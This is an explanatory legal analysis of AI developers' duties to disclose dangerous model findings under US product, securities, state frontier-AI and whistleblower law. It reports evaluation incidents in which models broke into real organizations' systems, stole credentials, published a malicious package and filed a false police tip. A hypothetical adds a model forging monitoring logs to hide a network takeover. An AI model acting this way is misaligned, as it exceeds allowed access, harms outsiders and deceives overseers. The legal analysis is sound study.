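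Warning a business customer may also satisfy the developer's duty to warn that customer's users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet this duty by adequately warning the buyer and reasonably relying on the buyer to pass the warning on. An AI developer that sent a hospital a clear notice could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the only warning were a sentence on page 150 of a system card.

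### What deployers must report themselves

Hospitals, carmakers and banks that use AI have reporting duties of their own. Most of these duties depend on what happened, not on whether AI was responsible.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California's data-breach law | An unauthorized person acquires certain unencrypted personal information | The people affected, within 30 days of discovery; for more than 500 residents, also the Attorney General within 15 days of telling them |
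| Medical-device reports, for manufacturers | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days |
| Medical-device reports, for hospitals | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The manufacturer within 10 working days, and also the FDA for a death |
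| Vehicle-crash reports, as amended in 2025 | A serious crash on a public road involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems | The federal highway safety agency, within five days |

Data-breach laws vary by state, and Merken and Scarcella note that federal rules in healthcare and finance can also apply to AI companies themselves. A company that only stores someone else's data usually reports a breach to the owner, which then tells the people affected. If a developer's AI agent leaks a clinic's patient files, the developer must tell the clinic promptly, or the patients may not find out in time.

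The rule for medical devices goes further than the state AI laws because it can require a report of a malfunction even if nobody was hurt. If an AI system for reading scans labels a large tumor as healthy tissue, the manufacturer may have to tell the FDA even when a radiologist catches the error in time. But the rule covers only products intended for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, so it usually doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same wrong answer. The crash rule does not require reports of near misses, such as when a car swerves toward a cyclist but stops in time.

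Colorado repealed its broader 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required developers to notify the state Attorney General and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a high-risk system had caused, or probably caused, unlawful discrimination. Its replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

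ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the general duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties for developers and deployers. A company must tell people when it has used such a tool to make a consequential decision about them. Someone who receives an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

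A rejected loan applicant could therefore learn that software influenced the decision without learning that the underlying model had deceived its developer in a test. That omission is reasonable if the test had nothing to do with lending. But if the model had invented facts about applicants' finances, the bank would need to know that to review the applicant's case meaningfully.

### When a model harms a stranger

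No general American statute appears to require a developer to tell a computer's owner that the developer's model broke into it. The common law helps in some cases. Under the older *Restatement* on torts, a person who realizes that their actions have created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an agent changed the settings on a hospital's drug pumps, the developer would have to act at once, and the obvious first step would be to call the hospital. The rule helps less when an agent copies a company's passwords, because the danger is mainly to the company's money and its customers' privacy.

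Three incidents in 2026 show how long outsiders can wait under these rules. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them a connection. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database and extracted credentials from a real company whose website shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The model eventually recognized that the company was real and continued anyway.

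| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organizations | April 2026 onward | July 24 | July 27, but it had not reached one of them by July 30 |
| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, both had records that could have revealed them, and Anthropic found all three cases within two days of starting to look. It began looking because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure also led to Anthropic's private warnings. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring and more thorough log reviews would have helped it find the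 problem sooner.

Searches of old logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other cases as serious. By then, the victim of the January break-in had gone at least six months without a warning.

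A late warning can also delay the victim's own notices. The database in the worst case held several hundred rows of live data. If those rows included protected information about Californians, the company that owned the database would have had to notify those people, but it could not have done so before learning of the breach. Had it first learned from Anthropic on July 27, its 30 days would have ended on August 26. The duty would probably apply even if a model is not an "unauthorized person" who can acquire data, because the data would have ended up on computers that people at Anthropic controlled.

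It can be hard to decide who counts as affected. In another of the July cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Anthropic notified that company and PyPI, and by September it said it had notified all affected parties. The other 14 systems also ran the malicious code, so a sensible notice rule would cover their owners even if the code took nothing.

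### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. Without breaking into anything, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

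The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay lasted 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72, then took nine more to tell the department. A rule requiring notice to victims within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by only six days, to October 1. The police therefore have a stronger complaint about Anthropic's monitoring than about its reporting, although nine days is still a long time to take to report a tip about a murder investigation.

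Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the incidents into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact "minimal" and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

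That judgment is accurate for the murder tip, but Anthropic was partly lucky. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never saw it. A more convincing message could have sent them after an innocent person. Slow detection can also allow a mistake to recur. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted one of its 20 stray visa applications in May and the other 19 in August. If Anthropic had caught the first one promptly, it might have prevented the rest.

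Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to leave names out of a public report, as long as the organizations get the full details. But withholding the names also makes the company's assessment harder to check. Outsiders know more about the Philadelphia case largely because the police gave their own account, including the dates.

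The incidents had political consequences that the earlier break-ins at private companies did not. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the October demand for immediate disclosure to Anthropic's reports about government systems. A State Department spokesman said that the visa applications had prompted the new task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But the White House statement gave private victims no enforceable right to a warning. Anthropic's decision to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), may protect them better.

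### Telling software makers about flaws

Models also find security flaws in other companies' software without breaking into anything. No general federal law requires a private finder to report them, but security researchers have an established practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and publishes the details later. The delay avoids helping attackers while the maker works on a fix, and the prospect of publication pressures a careless maker to protect its users.

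Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. For a flaw reported on March 1 and fixed on May 1, Google would publish the details on May 31. If the maker did nothing, Google would publish on May 30. In July 2025, Google also began announcing which product had a flaw within a week of reporting it to the maker, without describing the flaw. It applied this policy to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws.

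OpenAI's June 2025 policy for flaws that its systems find in outside software is looser. It sets no fixed deadline by default, because the company expected AI to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, than makers could quickly repair. This helps volunteers who maintain free software, but it gives slow commercial makers less reason to hurry. Volunteers also need reports they can trust. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-generated submissions. An AI developer that checks each flaw before reporting it and includes a suggested fix saves maintainers much of the work of verifying and repairing it.

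A report to a software maker, like one to the federal clearinghouse, describes the flaw more than the model that found it. A developer could fully follow this reporting practice without revealing that its model found the flaw in ten minutes or could find hundreds more.

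## How do lawyers advise a company that has made such a finding?

A company that has just made an alarming finding may have only days to work out which of these duties apply, often before its engineers understand what happened. Law firms have published much advice on this, mostly in short client alerts. A lawyer following it would preserve the records, escalate the finding, determine which laws cover the company, decide what is material, check the company's earlier statements and draft the reports.

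A hypothetical publicly traded developer has revenue well above $500 million, and its engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use an unreleased frontier model for everyday coding. On Monday, January 4, 2027, the first working day on which all three state laws apply, an engineer finds that the model has stolen administrator passwords and taken control of part of the company's research network. It has also forged monitoring logs to hide what it did, but nobody has been hurt.

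### Preserving the records

A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. On January 4 its lawyers would tell staff to keep everything related to the model and to turn off automatic deletion of chat messages. Recent court decisions confirm that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain AI prompts, outputs and activity logs, according to K&L Gates' *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work-Product Doctrine* (2026).

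After an AI incident, staff would need to keep the model's transcripts, the monitoring system's alerts and the network settings. They would also need a secure copy of the exact version of the model, so that investigators can test how often it does the same thing. Because this model forged some of the logs, they would need records from systems it could not alter. Stopping the model comes first, though. If saving evidence would give it time to do more damage, the engineers should cut it off and write down what evidence they lost.

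Employees can also accidentally create new evidence. Inside Privacy's *AI and Legal Privilege* describes a February 2026 ruling by Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. He held that privilege did not protect legal strategy that a criminal defendant had worked out with a public AI tool without instructions from his lawyer. An executive who asks a public chatbot whether the company must report the incident might later have to hand over the conversation.

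### Getting the finding to the right people

In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, calls internal escalation a "day one" obligation for developers. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. If the engineer tells nobody until January 8, both 72-hour deadlines may have passed before a lawyer hears about the forged logs.

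Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told the same publication that companies may find the 72-hour deadline difficult to meet, because there is usually "lots of chaos" after something goes wrong. A full investigation is difficult to finish in that time, but the first report can be a few sentences long and the company can amend it later.

Burgher Gray's *California AI Safety Legislation* (2025) recommends clear criteria for what counts as a critical incident and set routes for reporting one to senior leaders and lawyers. To make the criteria concrete, a company might require escalation whenever a model deceives a monitor, reaches an outside system or crosses a capability threshold in the company's framework. Gray and Noveroske (2026), in *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommend making one executive responsible for the accuracy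 of reports and having the general counsel review them. That executive needs a deputy, since a 72-hour reporting period can include a weekend.

Many public companies also have a disclosure committee, a group of senior staff who decide what investors need to be told. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002. They usually include the general counsel and senior finance staff. Few of these members could judge from a transcript whether a model was hiding something, so an AI developer should add someone from its safety team.

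The SEC can penalize a company whose findings don't reach the people who write its disclosures. First American Financial, a title insurance company, had a website flaw that exposed customers' documents, some containing Social Security numbers. Its security staff found the flaw in January 2019 but did not fix it. When a journalist asked about the flaw that May, executives issued public statements without knowing that the security staff had already found it. The SEC charged the company with having inadequate disclosure controls, which did not require proving that the statements were false. First American paid about $488,000 to settle in 2021.

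### Working out which laws apply

*Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025) puts an "applicability analysis" first on its list of preparations. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that first passed $500 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, perhaps before it had final revenue figures for 2026.

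Location matters most in New York, because the California and Illinois laws do not require a model to have any link to the state, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. In this example, the RAISE Act applies because the New York engineers use the model. If only the San Francisco staff had used it, the company could argue that it owed New York no report on this model.

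The lawyers must then decide whether the event is a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary work, so the event meets most elements of the deception provision. The uncertain element is whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk let companies set aside scenarios they can plausibly consider unrealistic. That advice is sensible for far-fetched dangers, but it would help this company less because its model has just taken over part of a network and concealed it. Suppose the lawyers conclude on January 4 that the facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred.

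### Deciding what is material, and when each report is due

Securities law and consumer law use different tests for materiality, so the company could find the same event material under one and not the other. Until it has decided whether the event is material and made any disclosure, it should stop executives from trading its shares and suspend any share buybacks.

On January 6 the disclosure committee decides that the takeover is a material cybersecurity incident, because rebuilding the network will delay the next model by three months. On January 11 investigators discover that the model had copied customers' unencrypted personal information to a public website, where strangers downloaded it. The company now has several deadlines:

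| Report | What starts the clock | Date in this example | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice to the police or another suitable authority | The company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Has not happened | Within 24 hours of that discovery |
| New York | The company learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
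| Illinois | The same | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
| SEC, on Form 8-K | The company decides that the cybersecurity incident is material | Wednesday, January 6 | Tuesday, January 12 |
| California (Cal OES) | The company discovers the incident | Monday, January 4 | Tuesday, January 19 |
| California data-breach notice to the people affected | The company discovers the data breach | Monday, January 11 | Wednesday, February 10 |

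Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that the four business days for the SEC filing run from the committee's decision. If the committee had decided on Friday, January 8, the filing would have been due on January 14. The state periods include weekends, and those in New York and Illinois run in hours. In those two states, if the company formed its belief at 10 a.m. on Monday, it should file by 10 a.m. on Thursday.

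California's deadline is the least certain, because CounselStack's online copy of the statute does not define "discovering". Gray and Noveroske advise companies to define it themselves. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California as requiring a report only once an incident has definitively taken place. On that reading, a company that firmly concluded on January 15 that an incident had occurred would have until January 30 to report it.

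An internal definition helps staff act consistently, but it does not bind a court. The company would also struggle to explain why it had still not "discovered" the incident a week after reporting it to New York and Illinois on January 7. The simplest course is to send California the same report on January 7. This fits Mohan's general advice that a company should try to meet the highest standard it reasonably can.

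### Checking what the company has already said

Before filing anything, the company should list its public claims about the model and its monitoring, including those in system cards, the safety framework, SEC filings, sales material, contracts and interviews. If the company says on its website that it monitors all internal use and the forged logs show a gap, it should correct the website at once. It should check its transparency documents in the same way, because Kumayama and colleagues warn that a framework published under SB 53 may also be subject to California's False Advertising Law.

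The law firm ZwillGen cautions developers against redacting so much that their disclosures become less useful. Redaction could also make a disclosure misleading if the removed passage contained the only admission that a safeguard had failed.

Private plaintiffs may compare the statements too. Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private lawsuits, but that SB 53 has no equally express bar. A customer who lost money might therefore try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation of SB 53. Whether a court would allow that is unsettled.

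### Drafting the reports

The state reports and the SEC filing should draw on one agreed set of facts that includes the date the company learned each one. Officials in New York can pass a report to the state's Attorney General, who could compare it with the 8-K. If the company told New York that the model had taken control of 400 servers but told investors that it had affected "a limited number", the company would have to explain the difference.

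The state forms call for an explanation of why the event *qualifies* as a critical safety incident, which is awkward for a company that is not sure it does. The company can avoid conceding that it qualifies by following the New York and Illinois test. For example, it could write that on January 4 it learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that an unreleased model had altered monitoring logs to conceal its use of stolen passwords.

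Reassurances are riskier than admissions at this stage. On January 7 the company could truthfully write that it had found no evidence of data leaving the network. But if nobody had looked yet, that would be a half-truth, and the discovery on January 11 would make that clear. It would be safer to say that the company had not finished checking. By January 12 the company knows about the leak and should disclose it in the 8-K if it is material. It does not have to give technical details that would hinder its response to the incident.

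Private agreements may also require the company to notify others. Insurers often require prompt notice of a possible claim, and Gray and Noveroske suggest checking directors' and employment liability policies in advance. The company should also review employees' confidentiality agreements, since the law protects some staff who report safety concerns outside the company.

### Can a company keep its test results privileged?

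Two related protections are available. **Attorney-client privilege** covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. **Work-product protection** covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation.

The leading case on privilege inside a company is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a subsidiary had made questionable payments to foreign officials. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege could cover what employees at any level told the company's lawyers to help it get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An official could not demand the answers that an engineer at an AI company gave to its lawyers, but could still ask the engineer under oath what the model had done.

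The privilege belongs to the company, so lawyers usually begin an interview by telling the employee that they represent only the company, which may later disclose what the employee says.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) describes how the bank Capital One lost work-product protection for its report on a data breach. The bank discovered in July 2019 that an intruder had taken data on about 106 million people. The next day it hired outside lawyers, who engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate and report to them. But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services.

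The court found that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, but the bank could not show that the report would have been much different without the prospect of litigation. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a "business critical" budget, and it gave the report to about 50 employees outside the legal department, as well as to regulators and its auditor. The court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing.

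Capital One objected that companies would stop planning ahead, or would avoid the investigators who knew their systems best. The judge replied that companies could use different firms, separate teams or a different scope of work. Other courts have since refused, on similar grounds, to protect breach reports, including in the 2021 *Clark Hill* and *Rutter's* cases, which Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* discusses. In a later case against McMenamins, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, the plaintiff sought both the report and the lawyers' emails copied to the investigators. The court rejected both kinds of protection for the report.

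A 2025 decision is more favorable to companies. Shareholders suing FirstEnergy, an electricity company, wanted the files from its internal investigations into a bribery scheme. A trial judge ordered the company to produce them because it had used the results for business decisions. The Sixth Circuit threw out that order, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025). FirstEnergy had hired lawyers because it faced criminal and civil investigations, and the court held that using their advice in business did not remove the files' protection from disclosure. Cadwalader's *Thumbs Up for Upjohn* describes the ruling as reaffirming *Upjohn*.

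The cases are fairly easy to reconcile, because FirstEnergy began its investigations in response to legal threats, while Capital One had arranged for its report before the breach. Most AI safety testing looks more like Capital One's report. A developer tests a model to decide whether to release it, to improve it and to follow its own framework, and would run the tests even if nobody sued.

| Document in the example | Likely protected? | Reason |
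|---|---|---|
| The model's activity logs | No | The company's systems record them automatically |
| A routine pre-release test report | No | The company needs it to decide on the release |
| Engineers' messages with a lawyer copied in | Usually not | Copying in a lawyer does not make a message a request for legal advice |
| An engineer's answers to a lawyer's questions | Yes, but not the facts | *Upjohn* |
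| An outside firm's report under an existing contract | Probably not | Capital One |
| A lawyer's memo on whether the company must report | Yes | It is legal advice |

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend two separate tracks, one for ordinary testing and another that outside lawyers direct to assess specific legal risks. They were writing under the 2023 executive order, when no court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming. The retailer Target used two tracks after a data breach, and a court protected the investigation that its lawyers ran. At an AI developer, lawyers might use the legal track to test whether a hiring tool discriminates illegally. It is harder to find a purely legal reason to test whether a model can escape from a sandbox.

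Keeping the tracks apart can also prevent safety problems from being fixed. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to share privileged results only with people who need them to address the legal risks, and to keep that group as small as possible, which might exclude an engineer who could fix the model. A developer should usually test for dangerous abilities and deception in the ordinary way, accept that opponents may see the results, and save privilege for its lawyers' analysis.

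The company can also lose privilege by sharing too much. Most federal appeals courts do not let a company show a privileged document to one agency and then withhold it from everyone else. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing from privileged tests, or as little as possible. That advice is hard to reconcile with the transparency reports that state laws now require. Eichen and colleagues also warn that releasing only the favorable results makes a court more likely to order release of the rest. A company can reduce the problem by basing its public reports on the underlying facts rather than the lawyers' memo.

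Starting in 2028, an Illinois act will complicate claims of privilege by giving the independent auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. FirstEnergy kept work-product protection for documents it shared with its auditor because an auditor is not an adversary, but ordinary attorney-client privilege is easier to lose. Developers' lawyers will probably argue that the auditor needs the test results but not the legal advice about them.

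If a company tells a court that it acted in good faith because its lawyers said it need not report the finding, it will probably have to reveal their advice. Mohan advises developers to keep an "objectively reasonable narrative" of how they approached each issue. A short factual record of who decided what, and why, would support a good-faith defense without exposing the legal memo.

### What directors have to do

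Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. In *In re Caremark* (1996), which involved a healthcare company that had paid doctors illegally, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later cases, directors are personally liable if they made no such effort, or had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders seldom win such suits, because they must prove bad faith and not just carelessness.

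*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) illustrates a complete lack of board effort. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so complying with ordinary food regulations was not enough to show that the board itself was overseeing it.

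For a company that sells little besides AI models, model safety is at least as central as food safety was to the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. A shareholder could cite that case against a board that never asked about containment failures. The argument would be harder against Alphabet's directors, who oversee many other businesses.

Delaware courts have been more reluctant to blame directors for failing to manage ordinary business risks. In 2022, one court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a huge cyberattack, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. The state AI statutes weaken that defense for AI developers. A board that ignored evidence that the company was violating its own framework would be ignoring a violation of SB 53.

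Directors will also find it harder to say they didn't know. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers must give officers and directors quarterly reports on concerns employees raise through the anonymous channel. If several employees wrote in October that the monitoring logs were easy to alter, and the board did nothing, those reports would become important evidence after January 4.

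In this example, the board should meet within days, ask what the company knows, and make one committee responsible for following up. The minutes should record the questions and answers. Since a 2025 change in Delaware law, shareholders who inspect a company's records before suing usually get only formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so anything left out of the minutes may look as though it never happened.

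### What if the company refuses to act?

A company's lawyer represents the company, not its executives. Under an American Bar Association model rule that most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to harm the company substantially must normally report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary.

Federal rules are stricter for lawyers who handle SEC matters. If such a lawyer sees credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, they must report it to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If the response is inadequate, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. For example, if the finance chief told a lawyer on January 11 to leave the network takeover out of the next day's 8-K, the lawyer would have to report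 it to the chief legal officer.

These rules cover violations of law, so they do not require a lawyer to escalate a dangerous capability that the company can lawfully keep secret. The lawyer may still advise disclosure on moral or practical grounds.

Lawyers must normally keep a client's secrets, with an exception for threats to life that differs between the three states:

- **New York** allows a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.
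- **Illinois** requires the lawyer to reveal it.
- **California** allows disclosure only to prevent a *criminal act* that is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm.

California's rule fits AI poorly because it requires a crime, and software cannot commit one. If an escaped model were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the threat to life would be obvious. But if the company refused to warn the hospital, its California lawyer would have to argue that the executives were committing a crime by leaving the model running. None of the three exceptions would normally cover the discovery that a securely stored model could help make a nerve agent, because harm would be neither likely nor reasonably certain.

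### Do disclosure duties discourage testing?

If every alarming test leads to reports, filings and evidence for plaintiffs, executives may decide to run fewer tests, leaving the company with fewer results to disclose. Eichen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that thorough red-teaming leaves a long paper trail, which opponents could use to show that a developer knew about a flaw and failed to act.

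The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on interviews with 69 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they told investigators not to as standard practice. One lawyer received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards.

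When investigators did write reports, lawyers often edited them. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". An investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, fearing that a client would carry out three of nine suggestions and then suffer a breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Several lawyers said they were least likely to ask for a report when the victim's security had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn may have the worst records of what went wrong.

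A deadline that starts with a formal determination gives a company a reason to avoid making one, a risk also seen in the car industry. Manufacturers must tell federal regulators about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and it paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting late. An investigation commissioned by the company found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to.

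Neither example shows that companies stopped looking for problems. Schwarcz and colleagues studied what happened after breaches, and they caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. The lawyers they interviewed worried mainly about lawsuits. A short confidential report to Cal OES adds little to that worry, so repealing SB 53 would leave most of it in place. AI developers will more likely keep testing but write down fewer frank conclusions. Raw transcripts would survive because computers record them automatically, but later engineers and outside reviewers would have to work out what the transcripts meant.

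Developers will keep measuring how well their models hack or do biology, because customers pay for those skills. Testing whether a model deceives its developer does less for sales, so a company that wanted fewer awkward results might cut back on those tests first, though doing so would still carry some risk under product liability law.

The remedies depend on what triggers the duty to disclose. If the duty covers only the assessments a company chooses to make, the periodic reports and minimum standards that Arnold and Llerena favor would help. They note METR's argument that regular reports also remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. If a deadline depends on a formal finding, as in the car industry, lawmakers could adopt the "reasonable belief" test that New York and Illinois use.

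Schwarcz and colleagues propose making material from a breach investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that companies that fear lawsuits would no longer need to route technical work through lawyers. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI might protect engineers' candid discussion of what went wrong while requiring the developer to hand over transcripts and test scores.

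People injured by a model would have good reason to object, because an engineer's warning is often the best proof that a company knew of a danger. American aviation has a narrower arrangement. Pilots and others can send NASA confidential reports of safety problems, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reported a near miss, without depriving accident victims of evidence.

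## How does a finding come out if the company stays silent?

A company may decide, rightly or wrongly, that it does not have to disclose a finding. Prosecutors and regulators can demand its records, but they need a reason to look. Outsiders seldom know about an unpublished test result, though an employee, an auditor or an outside evaluator might.

### What California protects

California protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and SB 53 added violations that AI staff can report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee can, for example, tell a government agency that the developer published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, broke its own framework or failed to report a critical safety incident.

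A dangerous finding often breaks no law. In that case SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can take this to:

- the state Attorney General;
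- a federal authority, which the law does not define and which may not include members of Congress;
- someone with authority over them at work;
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

Cal OES is missing from the list, even though it is the agency that receives the companies' own incident reports.

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended corporate networks, and lawfully tells nobody. SB 53 would protect a member of the developer's safety team who warned the Attorney General, if they reasonably believed the model could do a billion dollars of damage on its own. It would not protect a salesperson who saw the same result and gave the same warning. Even the safety team member might not be protected if the danger were that criminals would direct the model's attacks, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk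 includes cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human oversight.

Employees can report on more models than their employer must. The definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* refer to "foundation models", which include models below the computing threshold for a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore warn the state about a smaller model for which the company doesn't have to file an incident report.

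Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. An employee can use the channel in good faith but needs reasonable cause to sue for retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

An employee who sues must show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, according to FindLaw's text of the law. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it can also award attorney's fees. Tech Policy Press criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, while LawAI assumes that a successful employee would get damages. The law's section on retaliation doesn't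 mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for a missing transparency report.

SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. If any of the people who told Axios in November about uncontrollable internal models were employees, they took the risk of speaking without that express protection.

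### The late amendments

The bill originally protected contractors too. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments removed them and kept internal risk assessments out of public view. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety evaluations, so the bill no longer covered some of the people most likely to see an alarming result first. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late changes for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

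Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also find the protections inadequate as written, but think the state could make them adequate by interpreting the law generously. LawAI thinks "covered employee" probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety and might include anyone responsible for information security. A court could read the term much more narrowly. That uncertainty is a defect because employees have to decide whether to risk their jobs before any court has ruled.

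### Illinois and New York

Section 20 of Illinois's SB 315 copies most of the whistleblower wording in California's SB 53. Its main addition lets employees also report to the state's emergency management agency. Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which legislators broadened in 2024. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower rules, but the state's general labor law already protects more people than SB 53 does.

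| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Covered employees under SB 315; other employees under the general act |
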